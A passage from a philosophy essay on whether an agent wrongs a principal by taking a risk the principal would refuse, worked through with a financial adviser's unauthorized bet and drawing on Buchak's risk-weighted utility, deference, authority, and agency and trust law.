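The Simple Account has a related gap. We know what wrong the housemate risked, but it is less clear what wrong the adviser risked. A careful adviser can lose a client's money in a crash without wronging anyone. If it is wrong to lose money in a bet the client would have refused, then the wrong depends largely on the client's refusal, and we need to know why. Maheshwari could say instead that it is wrong, other things being equal, to leave someone $500,000 poorer. That gives the adviser a reason not to bet, but the likely gain is a reason to bet, and we can't tell from the account which reason is stronger.

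### The problem of paralysis

These explanations may not condemn the bet, but a right against risk can also condemn too much. In Smith's example, someone makes toast, which has a tiny chance, perhaps one in billions, of starting a fire that kills a neighbor. If people have a right that others not expose them to any risk of harm, making toast infringes it, and so does almost everything else anyone does. Philosophers call this the *problem of paralysis*. It is especially acute for advisers. Even the safest bond can default and even a bank can fail, so an adviser with a duty to expose savings to no risk could not invest or deposit them anywhere.

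Smith gives two reasons why it is no remedy to say that people have a right only against risks above some threshold, such as one in 500,000. In the first case, there is a single bullet among 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, and someone picks one at random, spins the cylinder and fires at a stranger's head. The chance of death is one in 600,000, which is under the threshold, but the act is still outrageous. In the second case, which Smith takes from David McCarthy, a man is getting rid of a toxic chemical. He can dump it in a pond, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of harming his only neighbor, or in a river, with a one-in-a-million chance of harming each of a million people downstream. A threshold between these two figures would make the river the more respectful choice, even though the chance of harming at least one person downstream is about 63 percent.

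McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, prefers to keep the right against every risk but make infringing it easier to justify. On this view, people may infringe a right when the good this does sufficiently outweighs the burden on the person who holds it. McCarthy measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the harm by its probability, so a one-in-ten chance of a ten-unit harm is as great a burden as a certain harm of one unit. Making toast imposes almost no burden on a neighbor, so the pleasure of eating it justifies the risk. Smith replies that this trivializes rights, because it is strange to say that you infringe your neighbor's rights every morning and that wanting breakfast justifies it.

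McCarthy's measure also puts a drive in the country on a par with a game of roulette, if both carry a one-in-a-million risk of death and give the same pleasure. He suggests that the difference lies in the player's intentions, because the player means to impose the risk and the driver only foresees it. Smith offers a counterexample in which someone whose toaster is broken agrees to play roulette on a neighbor, with very long odds, in return for a slice of toast. He wants only the toast, but he is hardly better than someone who plays for the thrill.

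Smith's solution is to distinguish two kinds of risk. One is ordinary probability, and the other depends on how much special explanation the harm would need if it happened. If the toaster burned the house down, we would ask about faulty wiring, or why nobody put the fire out. If the roulette player shot someone, we would need no special explanation, because the bullet had to be in some chamber. Smith proposes that people have a right against harms that would be a normal result of someone's action in this sense, however improbable they are.

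Smith and McCarthy are mainly concerned with injury and death, but Smith's distinction works quite well for savings. When a bet that loses one time in ten loses, the loss needs no special explanation, but it would if a safe plan lost most of the money. The distinction therefore separates the adviser's bet from the small risks that no adviser can avoid. It doesn't separate the cautious saver from a client who would have gladly taken the bet, since losing would be equally normal for both. If both have a right against the bet, an adviser can make it for the bold client only with their consent. McCarthy likewise begins from the thought that some risks, but not all, are permissible only if the person exposed agrees to them. For an adviser, it makes sense to draw this line by what the client has accepted, with some reasonable allowance for the risks that come with any investment.

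### Rights that vary with attitude to risk

Another way to set limits is to let the strength of the right depend on its holder's attitude to risk. We can see what this would change by starting from McCarthy's measure, by which the burden of the bet is a tenth of $500,000, or $50,000, and the good is nine tenths of $100,000, or $90,000. McCarthy thinks that the good must exceed the burden, probably by a lot. But that demand makes the most sense when one person bears the burden and others get the good. Here both go to the saver, so one could subtract the burden from the good. That would leave an average gain of $40,000 and no burden, so a right against the bet would have no strength.

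That calculation treats the saver as someone who cares only about averages. If the saver instead gives the one-in-ten chance of disaster the weight that such a person would give a two-in-ten chance, the burden is $100,000 and the good is $80,000. The bet is then bad for the saver by their own standards, and they have a right against it. With these numbers, the burden outweighs the good when the saver treats the one-in-ten chance like a chance of more than one in six. A saver who gives disaster less weight than that has no such right, and one who gives it far more weight has a stronger right. Bowen makes a similar adjustment in passing, assuming that the compensation a person is owed for a harm already takes account of their aversion to risk.

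The verdict on roulette is unchanged. The game offered the sleeper nothing, so the balance is against it unless she gave no weight to the chance of dying or enjoyed danger. This may be why philosophers who concentrate on roulette have so little need to discuss attitudes to risk. Almost everyone would reject the game, whereas people can reasonably disagree about the bet.

The proposal is much less attractive between strangers. A neighbor terrified of fire might give so much weight to a one-in-a-billion chance of one that they acquire a right that the people next door not make toast, and the problem of paralysis returns. A daredevil would have less protection from bad drivers, who can't tell which pedestrians are daredevils. Strangers need a common standard, and Placani notes that communities differ in how much risk they tolerate. An adviser deals with one client at a time and can ask how much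 weight the client gives a risk. It is a further question whether the client's own weights should decide the matter, but if they do, an adviser who bets without asking is also taking a chance on whether the client has a right against the bet.

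## The view that the principal's own attitude to risk must be followed

If a client's complaint about a risk depends on how much weight the client gives to losing, perhaps the adviser should have used that weight when choosing. This is *deference*, choosing for the principal by the principal's own attitude to risk. On this view, the adviser in the case of known caution did wrong by replacing the saver's attitude with a bolder one. The view is plausible only if the saver's caution was more than a mistake, so it helps to see how a sensible person could turn down a bet that pays better on average.

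### Expected utility and the weight of bad results

Like the diners Nate and Kate, two companions in *What we together risk* (2021) agree about the values and the odds but not about what to do, which in their case is whether to turn back. According to *expected utility theory*, the standard account of rational choice, they should agree about that too. The theory gives each possible result a utility, u, which measures how much the person values it, and a probability, p. It scores an option by its average utility:

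EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

A rational person picks the option with the highest score, and the companions agree on every number in the formula.

The philosopher Lara Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, defends a theory on which both companions may be rational. Her *risk-weighted expected utility theory* starts from the worst result, which the person is sure to get at least, and adds the possible improvements on it one at a time. With the results in order from worst (u₁) to best (uₙ), the score is:

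REU = u₁ + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃ + … + pₙ)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

The function r represents the person's attitude to risk. It takes the probability of getting at least a given improvement and returns the weight that improvement gets. An improvement that is certain must get a weight of 1, an impossible one must get 0, and a more likely improvement can't get less weight than a less likely one. Otherwise the function is up to the individual. If r(p) = p, the formula gives the same score as expected utility. A cautious person might have r(p) = p², which gives a weight of only a quarter to an improvement with a 50 percent chance.

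Let each thousand dollars count as one unit of utility. The saver is sure of at least 100 and has a 90 percent chance of 600 more, so the bet scores 100 + r(0.9) × 600. If r(p) = p, this is 640, more than the safe plan's 600. If r(p) = p², the extra 600 gets a weight of only 0.81, and the bet scores 586. A saver with the second function turns the bet down, although they value money and judge the odds just as a bolder client does. They would still take some risks, such as the same bet with an 8 percent chance of losing instead of 10, which scores about 608.

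When a gamble has more possible results, each further gain gets a smaller weight. In Buchak's example, someone can keep a dull job with a utility of 4 or join a start-up. The start-up has a 20 percent chance of a utility of 1, a 50 percent chance of 4, a 29 percent chance of 6 and a 1 percent chance of 7. Its expected utility is 4.01, slightly more than the dull job's. For a person with r(p) = p², the guaranteed 1 counts in full, the 80 percent chance of 3 more gets a weight of 0.64, the 30 percent chance of another 2 gets 0.09, and the 1 percent chance of the last 1 gets a weight of almost zero. The total is about 3.1, so this person keeps the dull job.

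Buchak argues that this is rational because averaging is only one way to combine the values of a gamble's possible results into a value for the whole gamble, and the utilities and probabilities don't require us to use it. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak 2019), she says people have to balance two goals: prudence, which is making sure that things don't go too badly, and venturesomeness, which is making sure that they have a chance of going very well. She thinks no argument shows that one of these matters more.

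She adds that differences in attitude matter most for large gambles that people take only once. People may reasonably differ over whether to take four dollars for certain or a single coin flip for ten dollars. But nearly everyone should prefer the flips in a long series of such choices, because they will almost certainly bring in about five dollars each on average. This may help explain why advisers and clients see the same bet differently. The saver will retire only once, while an adviser who makes hundreds of unrelated bets like the saver's can be fairly confident of the average.

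### A refusal with two explanations

The saver's refusal doesn't prove that they have a cautious attitude to risk. Suppose each extra dollar matters less to them the more they have, so that their utility is the natural logarithm of their savings in thousands. The safe plan has a utility of about 6.40. The bet has a 90 percent chance of 6.55 and a 10 percent chance of 4.61, for an average of about 6.36. A saver who follows the ordinary expected utility formula would therefore refuse the bet too. An adviser who has seen the saver turn down only one bet can't tell which explanation is right.

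The difference matters for the adviser's defense. If the saver values money in the second way, the bet was a poor one given how the saver values the results, and anyone who thinks that agents must respect their principals' values has to object to it. To test whether agents must also respect attitudes to risk, we need the case of the saver who values every dollar equally.

An adviser can tell the two apart by asking about results without mentioning risk, for example how much difference a further $100,000 would make to the saver's retirement. Health economists face the same problem when they measure how bad an illness is. Thoma explains in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* that most of their methods ask people to evaluate states of health that are certain. Another method, the standard gamble, uses people's risky choices, so its results are inaccurate if those people are not neutral about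 risk.

The second explanation also doesn't explain some patterns of choice. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe one that Maurice Allais published in 1953. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. But most also prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. On expected utility theory, the first preference means that 0.11 × u($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × u($5 million) + 0.01 × u($0), and the second means that it is smaller. No utilities for money can satisfy both. Buchak's theory can allow both, because for a cautious person a drop from certainty to 99 percent reduces the weight more than a drop from 11 percent to 10.

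### Three answers

To isolate the question about risk, Thoma supposes that the agent and the principal agree about the possible results and their odds, and that the agent knows the principal's attitude to risk. She distinguishes three answers. On the *permissive* answer, agents may use any attitude that a rational person could have, including their own. On the *required* answer, every agent must use the same attitude, whoever the principal is. That attitude might be neutral, so that agents always maximize the average result, or very cautious. On the *deferential* answer, agents must use the principal's attitude or, if they don't know it, their best guess after taking reasonable steps to find out.

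Thoma suggests that the answer may depend on the agent's role. Proxies make choices that the principal would ordinarily make, so they probably have more reason to defer to the principal's attitude to risk than officials who set rules for the public. Clatterbuck and colleagues draw a similar distinction for software that acts for its users. A *proxy agent* copies its user's attitude to risk, while the developers of an *off-the-shelf tool* set or limit the tool's attitude. Investors can already buy both kinds of service from people. A fund with a published level of risk is like an off-the-shelf tool, and investors who dislike that level can choose another fund. The saver had hired a proxy, and had no chance to learn the adviser's attitude to risk beforehand and decide whether to accept it.

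The required answer is attractive when an agent can't learn about each principal. Thoma notes that health economists often treat everyone as neutral about risk when they add up expected years of healthy life. But the answer has strange results for a single client whom the adviser knows well. If the required attitude is neutral, the adviser ought to have made the bet, and keeping to the safe plan out of respect for the saver's caution would have been the wrong choice. If the required attitude is very cautious, the adviser must turn the bet down even for a client who loves such bets. According to Thoma, those who explicitly defend the answer are mostly thinking of cases where the principal's attitude is unknown.

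### Why an agent should defer

Makins (2023), in *Patients, doctors and risk attitudes*, argues for deference by extending a principle most doctors already accept. In an example with two invented diseases, a doctor doesn't know whether a patient has examplitis, which is mostly harmless, or caseopathy, which is severe and disabling. A treatment cures caseopathy but does nothing for examplitis, and it always has unpleasant side effects. Withholding the treatment is the riskier option, because it could lead to either the best result or the worst. Few people now dispute that the doctor should go by the patient's view of how bad the side effects and the disability would be. Makins thinks the two usual reasons for this also apply to the patient's attitude to risk.

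One reason to follow the principal's own attitude to risk is respect for autonomy. When patients can't choose for themselves, doctors can still respect their autonomy by trying to choose as they would have chosen, which is why the law gives weight to instructions that people write in advance. A patient's choice would have depended partly on their attitude to risk, so a doctor who ignores that attitude is not really approximating the patient's choice.

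The other reason is the duty to promote the patient's wellbeing. One theory holds that wellbeing consists in getting what we prefer, and another that our preferences are merely good evidence of what is good for us. On either theory, Makins sees no reason to treat a preference for a less risky treatment differently from a preference for a less painful one. According to Thoma, Buchak has similarly argued that people's attitudes to risk help determine which gambles are in their interests.

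An example in *What to do when a transformative experience might change your attitudes to risk* (2023) shows how a patient's attitude to risk could determine which treatment others should choose. Treatment 1 has a one-in-four chance of a result worth 10 and otherwise gives 7, for an average of 7.75. Treatment 2 has a one-in-four chance of a result worth only 2 and otherwise gives 10, for an average of 8. If the patient's friends and family report that the patient always goes by averages, the people choosing should pick Treatment 2. But for a patient with r(p) = p², Treatment 1 scores about 7.2 and Treatment 2 only 6.5, so they should pick Treatment 1, even if this patient has the same illness and the same values as the first.

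The argument from wellbeing is less secure than it looks. If attitudes to risk are only ways of pursuing what people value, and not part of what they value, then an adviser who takes bold risks to increase the saver's wealth is still pursuing what the saver wants. Thoma mentions an account by Jacob Nebel and Buchak herself (2021) that leads to much the same conclusion. On this account, if people with different reasonable attitudes to risk would disagree about which of two gambles is better for a person, there is no fact about which is better, whatever that person's own attitude is. The saver's bet is an example, since reasonable people could accept or refuse it. If Nebel and Buchak are right, the adviser chose an option that the saver would have refused, but not one that was worse for the saver.

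Defenders of deference may therefore do better to rely on autonomy. In *Risk and asymmetry in development ethics*, Jonker (2020) describes a rescuer who has to get through a neighbor's front door to save someone from choking. The rescuer can kick the door down or use explosives, which is easier but has a small chance of burning down the house. Suppose the neighbor's average loss is the same either way. If the house burns down, Jonker thinks the rescuer could not defend the choice by saying that the two options looked equivalent, because the neighbor may care much more about losing the house than the average reflects. On Jonker's view, attitudes to risk are like values in that people use them to make sense of their choices and shape their lives. Imposing a gamble that someone would have refused takes away some of their control over their own life.

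Jonker allows that people often do well to hand control to someone else, such as a professional adviser. But they keep an interest in that person's using the control in a way that responds to them. This describes the saver's position quite well. People hire advisers because advisers know more about investments, and it doesn't follow that they want the adviser's nerve along with the adviser's knowledge. (Some cautious people do, and wish they were bolder, but nothing suggests that the saver is one of them.)

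The argument also explains how the saver could have a complaint after winning. The rescuer reduces the neighbor's control over their house by using the explosives, whether or not there is a fire. If the explosives destroy only the door, most neighbors probably wouldn't mind much. The saver has more reason to mind, because the adviser was working for the saver and was in no hurry, while the rescuer faced an emergency and had never agreed to look after the neighbor's affairs.

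### Choosing more cautiously than the principal would

Deference applies to bold principals as well as cautious ones. If Makins's patient likes taking chances, the doctor may have to withhold the treatment and accept the risk of a severe disability. Many doctors would be reluctant, and Luc Bovens (2015) thinks this can be reasonable. As Thoma quotes him, an agent may choose "more conservatively for other people than these people would choose for themselves", even when those people would choose rationally and with full information. Agents feel responsible for what happens to the people they act for, and may decide that they can't let a disaster happen while they are in charge.

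Thoma doubts that these feelings can justify the choice directly. If the agent's future guilt counts as one of the bad results, the agent is no longer choosing purely for the principal. Thoma takes Bovens's point to be that the feelings are fitting, which suggests that agents have some freedom to decide which attitude to risk to use. But then it is unclear why they may be more cautious than the principal but not less. An agent could just as well feel responsible for a chance that the principal missed.

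Bovens's claim doesn't help the adviser, who departed from the saver's attitude in the other direction. To defend the bet this way, the adviser needs the fully permissive answer, which lets the agent choose the attitude to risk. That is hard to accept for a paid proxy. The saver could have hired any of a dozen advisers with the same information about the same investments, and on the permissive answer the saver's retirement could properly depend on how much appetite for risk the chosen adviser happened to have.

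Experiments on how people choose for others give the permissive answer some support. Thoma cites a meta-analysis by Evan Polman and Kaidi Wu (2020), which found that people's predictions of what others would choose have little to do with what they choose for them. Whether people are more cautious or bolder for others depends on the setting. According to the review of earlier studies in *I can take the risk, but you should be safe*, people usually take the same risks with money for others as for themselves, but take more risks for others in relationship decisions where little is at stake. Eric Stone and Liesl Allgaier found that, where participants valued risk-taking, they judged it more inappropriate to choose cautiously for someone else than for oneself. So people don't always see caution as the safe choice for an agent, though Bovens's remark might lead us to expect that they do.

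Thoma observes that only the permissive answer avoids the conclusion that people regularly fail in their obligations when they choose for others. This is a small advantage, because it is often hard to know how much risk another person would accept, and people could be bad at deferring even if they ought to.

### When the agent does not know

Deference gives no direct guidance when the principal's attitude to risk is unknown. In Buchak's best-known example, an acquaintance has shoulder pain that is equally likely to come from a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat will relieve a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle. Ice will do nothing for a spasm, leaving moderate pain, and will slightly relieve a pulled muscle. People could reasonably choose either for themselves, but Buchak thinks you should choose ice for the acquaintance unless you know they would take the risk of using heat.

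She derives the *Risk Principle* from such cases. We should use a person's own attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise assume that they have the most cautious attitude within reason. She contrasts this with buying ice cream for a friend whose tastes we don't know, where we may pick a flavor at random or go by what most people like. With risk, she thinks that if a sizable minority would refuse a gamble, it isn't enough that most people would take it.

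Buchak also applies the rule to lucky guesses. If you choose heat, you are open to criticism even if the shoulder turns out to have a spasm, and even if your acquaintance would have chosen heat. This is about as close as she comes to the saver's question. But she is judging the person who chose, and she doesn't say that the acquaintance has a grievance.

In 2019 Buchak tentatively estimated that the most cautious reasonable person would give the worse half of the possible results nearly five times as much weight as the better half, which corresponds roughly to r(p) = p^2.5. For such a person, the saver's bet scores about 561, well below the safe plan. She rules out considering only the worst result, because that leaves no room for venturesomeness.

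Oddly, the rule protects people only from too much risk. A bold client whose adviser plays safe misses a gain they would have tried for, and it isn't obvious why they have less to complain about than a cautious client whose adviser gambles. Buchak (2017) gives a partial reason, that we owe people a stronger justification when they end up badly. If you treat an acquaintance with ice and they are left in moderate pain, you can explain that heat might have caused intense pain. But if you use heat and it causes intense pain, it sounds irresponsible to explain that it might have brought relief. This supports some caution, but it doesn't show that agents should assume a principal is as cautious as anyone could reasonably be. A bold person might reasonably want a stronger justification than most people would for missing a good result.

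Two years later, Buchak wrote that she did not know why there is an asymmetry, and defended it with an example. She drives a carpool and discovers that the rear seatbelts are broken. She would need everyone's permission to drive them like that, but not to fix the belts and arrive late, even if they would all rather have gone without belts. The example is convincing, but nobody in it loses more than a few minutes through caution. If an adviser kept a young client's pension in cash for forty years because nobody had established how the client felt about risk, the client would have a serious complaint. Buchak can reply that this much caution is unreasonable, but then her rule depends heavily on where the limits of reason are, which she describes as speculative.

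Thoma discusses another of Buchak's proposed justifications, which treats a choice under risk as a question of fairness among the people the principal might become. The saver who retires on $100,000 is worse off than the one who retires on $700,000, so the poorer saver's claim comes first. Thoma asks why this claim should disappear when the agent learns that the principal is bold. One possible answer is that people may give up a protection that exists for their own sake. But the rule would then depend on the principal's consent, and Buchak has left open whether agents need consent or only knowledge of the principal's preferences. In a conference talk in July, Buchak (2026) developed the connection between taking risks for one person and distributing benefits and burdens among many, and used it to frame a single principle for known and unknown attitudes to risk.

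Other philosophers question whether agents who don't know their principal's attitude to risk should always be cautious. Hecht (2021), in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, argues that an agent may sometimes choose a gamble for another person even though a safer option is better on average. This is easiest to justify when people are vulnerable and have only bad options. Suppose a client in a coma has $50,000 but needs $200,000 to cover rent and medicine in old age. A bet has a one-in-five chance of paying $200,000 and otherwise loses everything. The bet is worth only $40,000 on average, but refusing it guarantees that the client will be poor. Hecht thinks the agent needs a justification that the client could accept whether the bet wins or loses, and "It was your only chance of a decent life" might be one.

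Jonker, by contrast, thinks vulnerability calls for caution. Poor people often can't recover from a loss, so when an agent can't reliably learn their attitudes to risk, Jonker would have the agent reject the option that is riskier for them, other things being equal. This rule is narrower than Buchak's because it covers only losses to vulnerable people, and it applies most clearly when the options are equally good on average. Jonker also disagrees with Hecht less than it seems, because Jonker is mostly concerned with people who could fall into poverty, while the client in the coma is already heading there. Hecht's argument doesn't excuse the adviser, because the saver would be comfortable under the safe plan. Jonker's rule doesn't settle the saver's case either, because the bet was better on average.

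It is sensible for most advisers to ask clients how they feel about risk. Jonker holds that people should, where practicable, take part in decisions that expose them to risk, partly because agents are bad at finding out people's attitudes in other ways. Asking can mislead when the person has a reason to pretend. For example, workers who badly need a job may act as though they don't mind a dangerous factory. But a saver has little reason to mislead their own adviser, and Makins points out that financial planners already have methods for measuring attitudes to risk, which the adviser in the case of unknown attitude could have used.

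### Three versions of the bet

In the case of known caution, the adviser does nothing wrong under the permissive answer, since a neutral attitude to risk is reasonable, and under a requirement of neutrality the adviser would have to place the bet. Deference forbids the bet, as do Bovens's more limited permission and a requirement to be very cautious. But if every agent must be very cautious, the saver's own attitude is irrelevant, and a client who loved gambling would have the same complaint. Only deference gives the saver a complaint that depends on their own caution. That complaint is also about how the adviser chose, and whatever the bet paid later, it scored 586 against 600 on the day the adviser placed it.

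When the adviser doesn't know the saver's attitude to risk, the verdicts are the same but the reasons change. The adviser was at fault for not asking. If there had been no way to ask, Buchak's rule would still have required the safe plan, and Thoma notes that Bovens agrees with Buchak about erring on the side of caution when the attitude is unknown. The saver was in fact cautious, so the adviser unknowingly overrode their attitude. If the saver had been bold, the adviser would have been just as careless, but it is harder to see what the saver could complain of, since they would have got the gamble they would have picked.

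In the forbidden bet, the saver's instruction is good evidence of their attitude, so under deference, the bet is wrong for the same reason as in the case of known caution. Those who accept the permissive answer, or require neutrality, can condemn the bet only because the adviser disobeyed. Most people would probably say that the adviser treated the saver worse in the forbidden bet than in the case of known caution. Deference doesn't easily explain this difference, because the adviser could have known the saver's attitude equally well in both cases.

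## The view that exceeding one's authority is a wrong whatever the result

The forbidden bet seems worse than the same bet in the case of known caution, and the natural explanation is that the saver had already ruled it out. The savings belonged to the saver, who let the adviser invest them on condition that the adviser made no bets of this kind. An agent's *authority* is the permission to act that the principal has given them, with its limits. On the authority view, an agent who exceeds those limits wrongs the principal by making a decision that belonged to the principal.

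Neither the size of the risk nor the result affects whether this wrong occurs. If the saver had told the adviser not to buy shares in a tobacco company, the adviser would wrong the saver by buying a few, even if they were the safest investment in the account and doubled in price.

The authority view sometimes differs from deference. Suppose a client who loves risk tells the adviser to make no large bets this year and gives no reason. If deference were the only rule, the instruction would matter only as evidence of the client's attitude to risk, and an adviser with better evidence could set it aside. The adviser must obey on the authority view, and most people would probably agree. Now suppose a client as cautious as the saver says, "Take whatever risks you think best, and don't call me about it." Deference still requires the safe plan, but the authority view seems to allow the bet. This case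 is harder because the client may not have realized how much an adviser might stake.

### The intruder who takes a nap

The philosopher Arthur Ripstein imagines letting himself into your home while you are out, using burglary keys that do not damage the lock. He naps in your bed in a hairnet and his own lint-free pajamas, and he is too light to wear out the mattress. Healey (2017), in *Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis*, takes it as clear that Ripstein wrongs you without harming you. Ripstein uses the case to argue for replacing John Stuart Mill's harm principle with a principle of sovereignty. Roughly, you have authority over your own body and property, so it is up to you who sleeps in your bed.

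The example is useful because Ripstein, unlike the housemate who endangers the sleeper by playing Russian roulette, puts nobody in danger and overrides nobody's attitude to risk. If he still wrongs you, it is apparently because he used something of yours without your permission.

Courts have long treated land in this way. vLex's *Intentionally Inflicted Physical Harms* includes *Dougherty v. Stepp*, an 1835 case from North Carolina. A man took a surveyor onto someone else's unfenced land and surveyed part of it, claiming it as his own, but marked no trees and cut no bushes. The trial judge told the jury that this was not a trespass, but the appeal judges held that every unauthorized entry is one. They reasoned that damage to the land could affect how much money the owner received, but not whether there had been a trespass.

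Unlike the winning bet, the nap doesn't leave you better off. But suppose Ripstein also notices a leaking pipe and fixes it, saving you from a flood. You might be grateful for the repair and still change the locks to keep him out. The adviser also differs from a burglar because the saver gave them some authority, as an owner might let a house sitter use the kitchen but not the bed. The limits of a house sitter's permission can be unclear, but not when the owner has stated them.

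A more serious worry is that, on this view, small breaches count for too much. The philosopher Sobel raises this problem for people who believe in very strong rights over oneself and one's property, since they seem to have to treat kicking up dust, or letting a little harmless pollution drift onto someone, as a grave matter. Defenders of the authority view can reply, as the judges did about the survey, that a wrong can be real but slight.

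The authority view may explain why the saver has a complaint about the forbidden bet, but it cannot explain on its own why that complaint is serious. Suppose the adviser had instead ignored an instruction by moving the saver's money between two equally safe bonds. The saver would have only a small complaint. The adviser lacks authority in both cases, so something else must explain why the complaint about the bet is much larger, and the obvious candidate is the risk.

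### Owens on the interest in authority

The simple view, that someone who ends up better off has no complaint, assumes that rights protect their holders' interests. The nap seems to set back none of your interests. Healey discusses David Owens's attempt, in *Shaping the Normative Landscape* (2012), to explain such wrongs by adding to the interests people have. Owens thinks we have *normative interests*, which are interests in what is obligatory, wrong or blameworthy. One is the *permissive interest*, an interest in being able to "determine by declaration whether something constitutes a wronging." Healey applies this to property. You have an interest in its being true that people wrong you if they use your bed without your consent. Owens insists that the permissive interest is not just an interest in controlling what happens to you, or in any other ordinary good such as pleasure or knowledge.

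For Owens, a social convention makes the nap a wrong, and having that convention serves the permissive interest. Owens doesn't claim that the nap itself damages this interest. The saver likewise has an interest in it counting as a wrong for the adviser to gamble their savings without permission. A convention that advisers need permission serves this interest whether a particular bet wins or loses, so the extra $100,000 doesn't affect whether the adviser wronged the saver.

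Healey objects that this explains very little. If someone sets you on fire, we understand why they wrong you because we can see how it makes your life worse. But suppose Sally says that a man wrongs a stranger on another continent by singing a nursery rhyme, because the stranger has an interest in his not singing. Her explanation has the same form, but it fails unless she can show how the singing affects the stranger's life. Healey thinks Owens has the same problem, because it isn't clear how your life goes better merely because an act *counts* as wronging you, apart from what the convention does for your privacy, your control over your home and so on.

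Healey also finds some of the theory's consequences hard to believe. Because surgery without consent could conceivably do no harm, Owens has to say that the central wrong in it concerns the permissive interest, not the patient's body or control over their life. And because normative interests produce wrongs only where there is a suitable convention, Owens accepts that even rape, considered apart from the harm it causes, is a wrong only where such a convention exists.

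Owens can answer that there are usually secondary wrongs too, which involve ordinary interests and don't depend on conventions. Healey replies that this produces too many wrongs. A patient might freely consent to an operation without choosing it, in the sense of intending it to go ahead. Healey says Owens's answer would let this patient complain of a secondary wrong, when in fact they have no complaint. A client who signs a form allowing the bet, while privately hoping that the adviser won't place it, is in much the same position.

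The role of conventions is less troubling in the saver's case than in cases of assault. Retirement accounts and financial advisers exist only because of conventions, so it would not be strange if the wrongs that advisers commit also depended on conventions. The objection that the permissive interest explains nothing is harder to answer.

Healey suggests a different account, based on T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. You could reasonably reject a principle that lets people use your bed whenever they wish, because you have interests in privacy and autonomy. Those interests support a general principle under which you can legitimately expect people to stay out. Ripstein wrongs you by violating that expectation, even if he sets back none of your interests on this occasion.

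Savers could similarly reject a principle that lets advisers ignore instructions whenever they expect to do better. Advisers are often wrong about this, and clients could hardly plan their retirements without knowing whether their instructions would be followed. No adviser could follow the narrower principle that a defender of the simple view might suggest, which permits ignoring instructions only when the result will be good, because that would require knowing in advance how the bet would turn out. Healey's approach thus gives the saver a complaint even after a win, without appealing to a mysterious new interest. It also makes authority less basic than it is for Ripstein, because the limits of authority depend on what clients need from their advisers.

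### What the law requires of agents and trustees

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) is an influential summary of American law about agents. Under section 8.09, agents have a duty to act only within their actual authority and to comply with the principal's lawful instructions. Section 8.09 does not mention profit or loss. Section 8.01 contains a separate duty to act loyally for the principal's benefit. The adviser, who was trying to make the saver richer, could have met that duty and still breached section 8.09.

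Agents have actual authority if, at the time they act, they reasonably believe from what the principal has communicated that the principal wishes them to act that way. What matters is the agent's belief on the day of the bet, so a profit months later can't supply authority that the adviser lacked. (Whether the principal can supply it by approving afterward is a separate issue.)

This helps with the puzzle about the two versions of the bet. The adviser acted without authority in both. Even when the saver had given no instruction, the adviser could hardly have believed that someone they knew to be so cautious wanted their retirement savings bet. But in the forbidden bet the adviser also disobeyed an instruction, which gives the saver an additional complaint and may be why that bet seems worse.

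Trust law separates conduct from results more explicitly. Under section 8 of the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a model law for American states, courts judge whether trustees invested prudently by the circumstances at the time, not by hindsight. According to the official comment, printed with *Reviewing compliance* in the Colorado Revised Statutes, "Trustees are not insurers" and not every decision will succeed. The New Hampshire General Court's *Reviewing Compliance* adds that the test is the trustee's conduct, not the return on the investment.

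The comment is mainly about protecting trustees whose sensible investments lose money. But if a loss doesn't show that a trustee was careless, then a lucky trustee can't use a gain as a defense against the charge of carelessness.

A risk can be prudent without being authorized. If the saver had another $10 million, risking $500,000 might have been prudent, but the adviser would still have had no right to do it after the saver said no.

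### Who keeps the profit

In a related area, some legal systems let people complain about what was done on their behalf and still keep the gain, though it may seem inconsistent for the saver to complain about the bet and keep the $700,000. *Management of Another's Affairs without a Mandate (Negotiorum Gestio)* (Jansen, 2012) describes these rules, originally Roman, about people who manage someone else's affairs without being asked. Lawyers have applied them to people who repair an absent owner's house and even to someone who buys a stamp for a collector.

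Under the traditional rules, the principal can claim whatever the manager gained by managing the principal's affairs, as well as damages for mismanagement, regardless of the manager's motive or whether the intervention was justified. Jansen explains that principals need even more protection against selfish managers than against well-meaning friends. The manager's own claims, such as for expenses, succeed only if the intervention was justified. So if a stranger secretly invests your money at a profit, you can claim the profit without accepting that the stranger was entitled to invest it.

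Jansen notes that the common law of countries such as England and the United States has no general institution of this kind, while German law applies one very widely. The relevant part of the German Civil Code, *Agency without specific authorisation*, is meant for uninvited helpers rather than advisers with a contract, but it deals directly with acts that go against an owner's wishes.

Suppose a neighbor looks after an absent woman's affairs without being asked and puts her savings into the saver's bet, knowing that she hates gambling. Under section 677, the neighbor must act as her interests require, taking account of her real or presumed will. If the bet loses, section 678 makes the neighbor liable for the damage, however carefully they chose the investment, because they should have realized that stepping in was against her will.

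If the bet wins, there is no damage to compensate under section 678, but the neighbor doesn't get the rights of an approved helper either. Under section 683, the neighbor can claim expenses like someone she had engaged only if the intervention matched both her interest and her real or presumed will. The profit might show that the bet was in her interest, but not that she wanted it.

When the neighbor doesn't meet the conditions of section 683, section 684 requires the woman to return what she gained from the intervention, under the rules on unjust enrichment. This makes more sense if she has to return only what the neighbor contributed, such as dealing fees the neighbor paid. Read alone, the section might seem to give the neighbor the winnings, but that would conflict with the traditional claim that Jansen describes.

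The code makes exceptions for emergencies and certain public duties. A helper who tries to avert imminent danger is liable only for intent and gross negligence. Under section 679, the principal's objection doesn't count if a duty in the public interest or a legal duty of maintenance would not be fulfilled in time without the intervention. Neither exception covers a bet that simply looked profitable. Jansen says it is obvious that people need not tolerate interference that is useful but not strictly necessary.

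### Kerviel's hidden profit

Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, took a far larger unauthorized gamble. According to the bank's internal investigation, *Mission Green* (2008), his desk had a risk limit of €125 million. During 2007 he secretly bet on falling share prices, and by the end of October his position in stock index futures had reached €30 billion, or 240 times the desk's limit. He closed it in November. By December 31 he had made the bank a hidden profit of €1,487 million.

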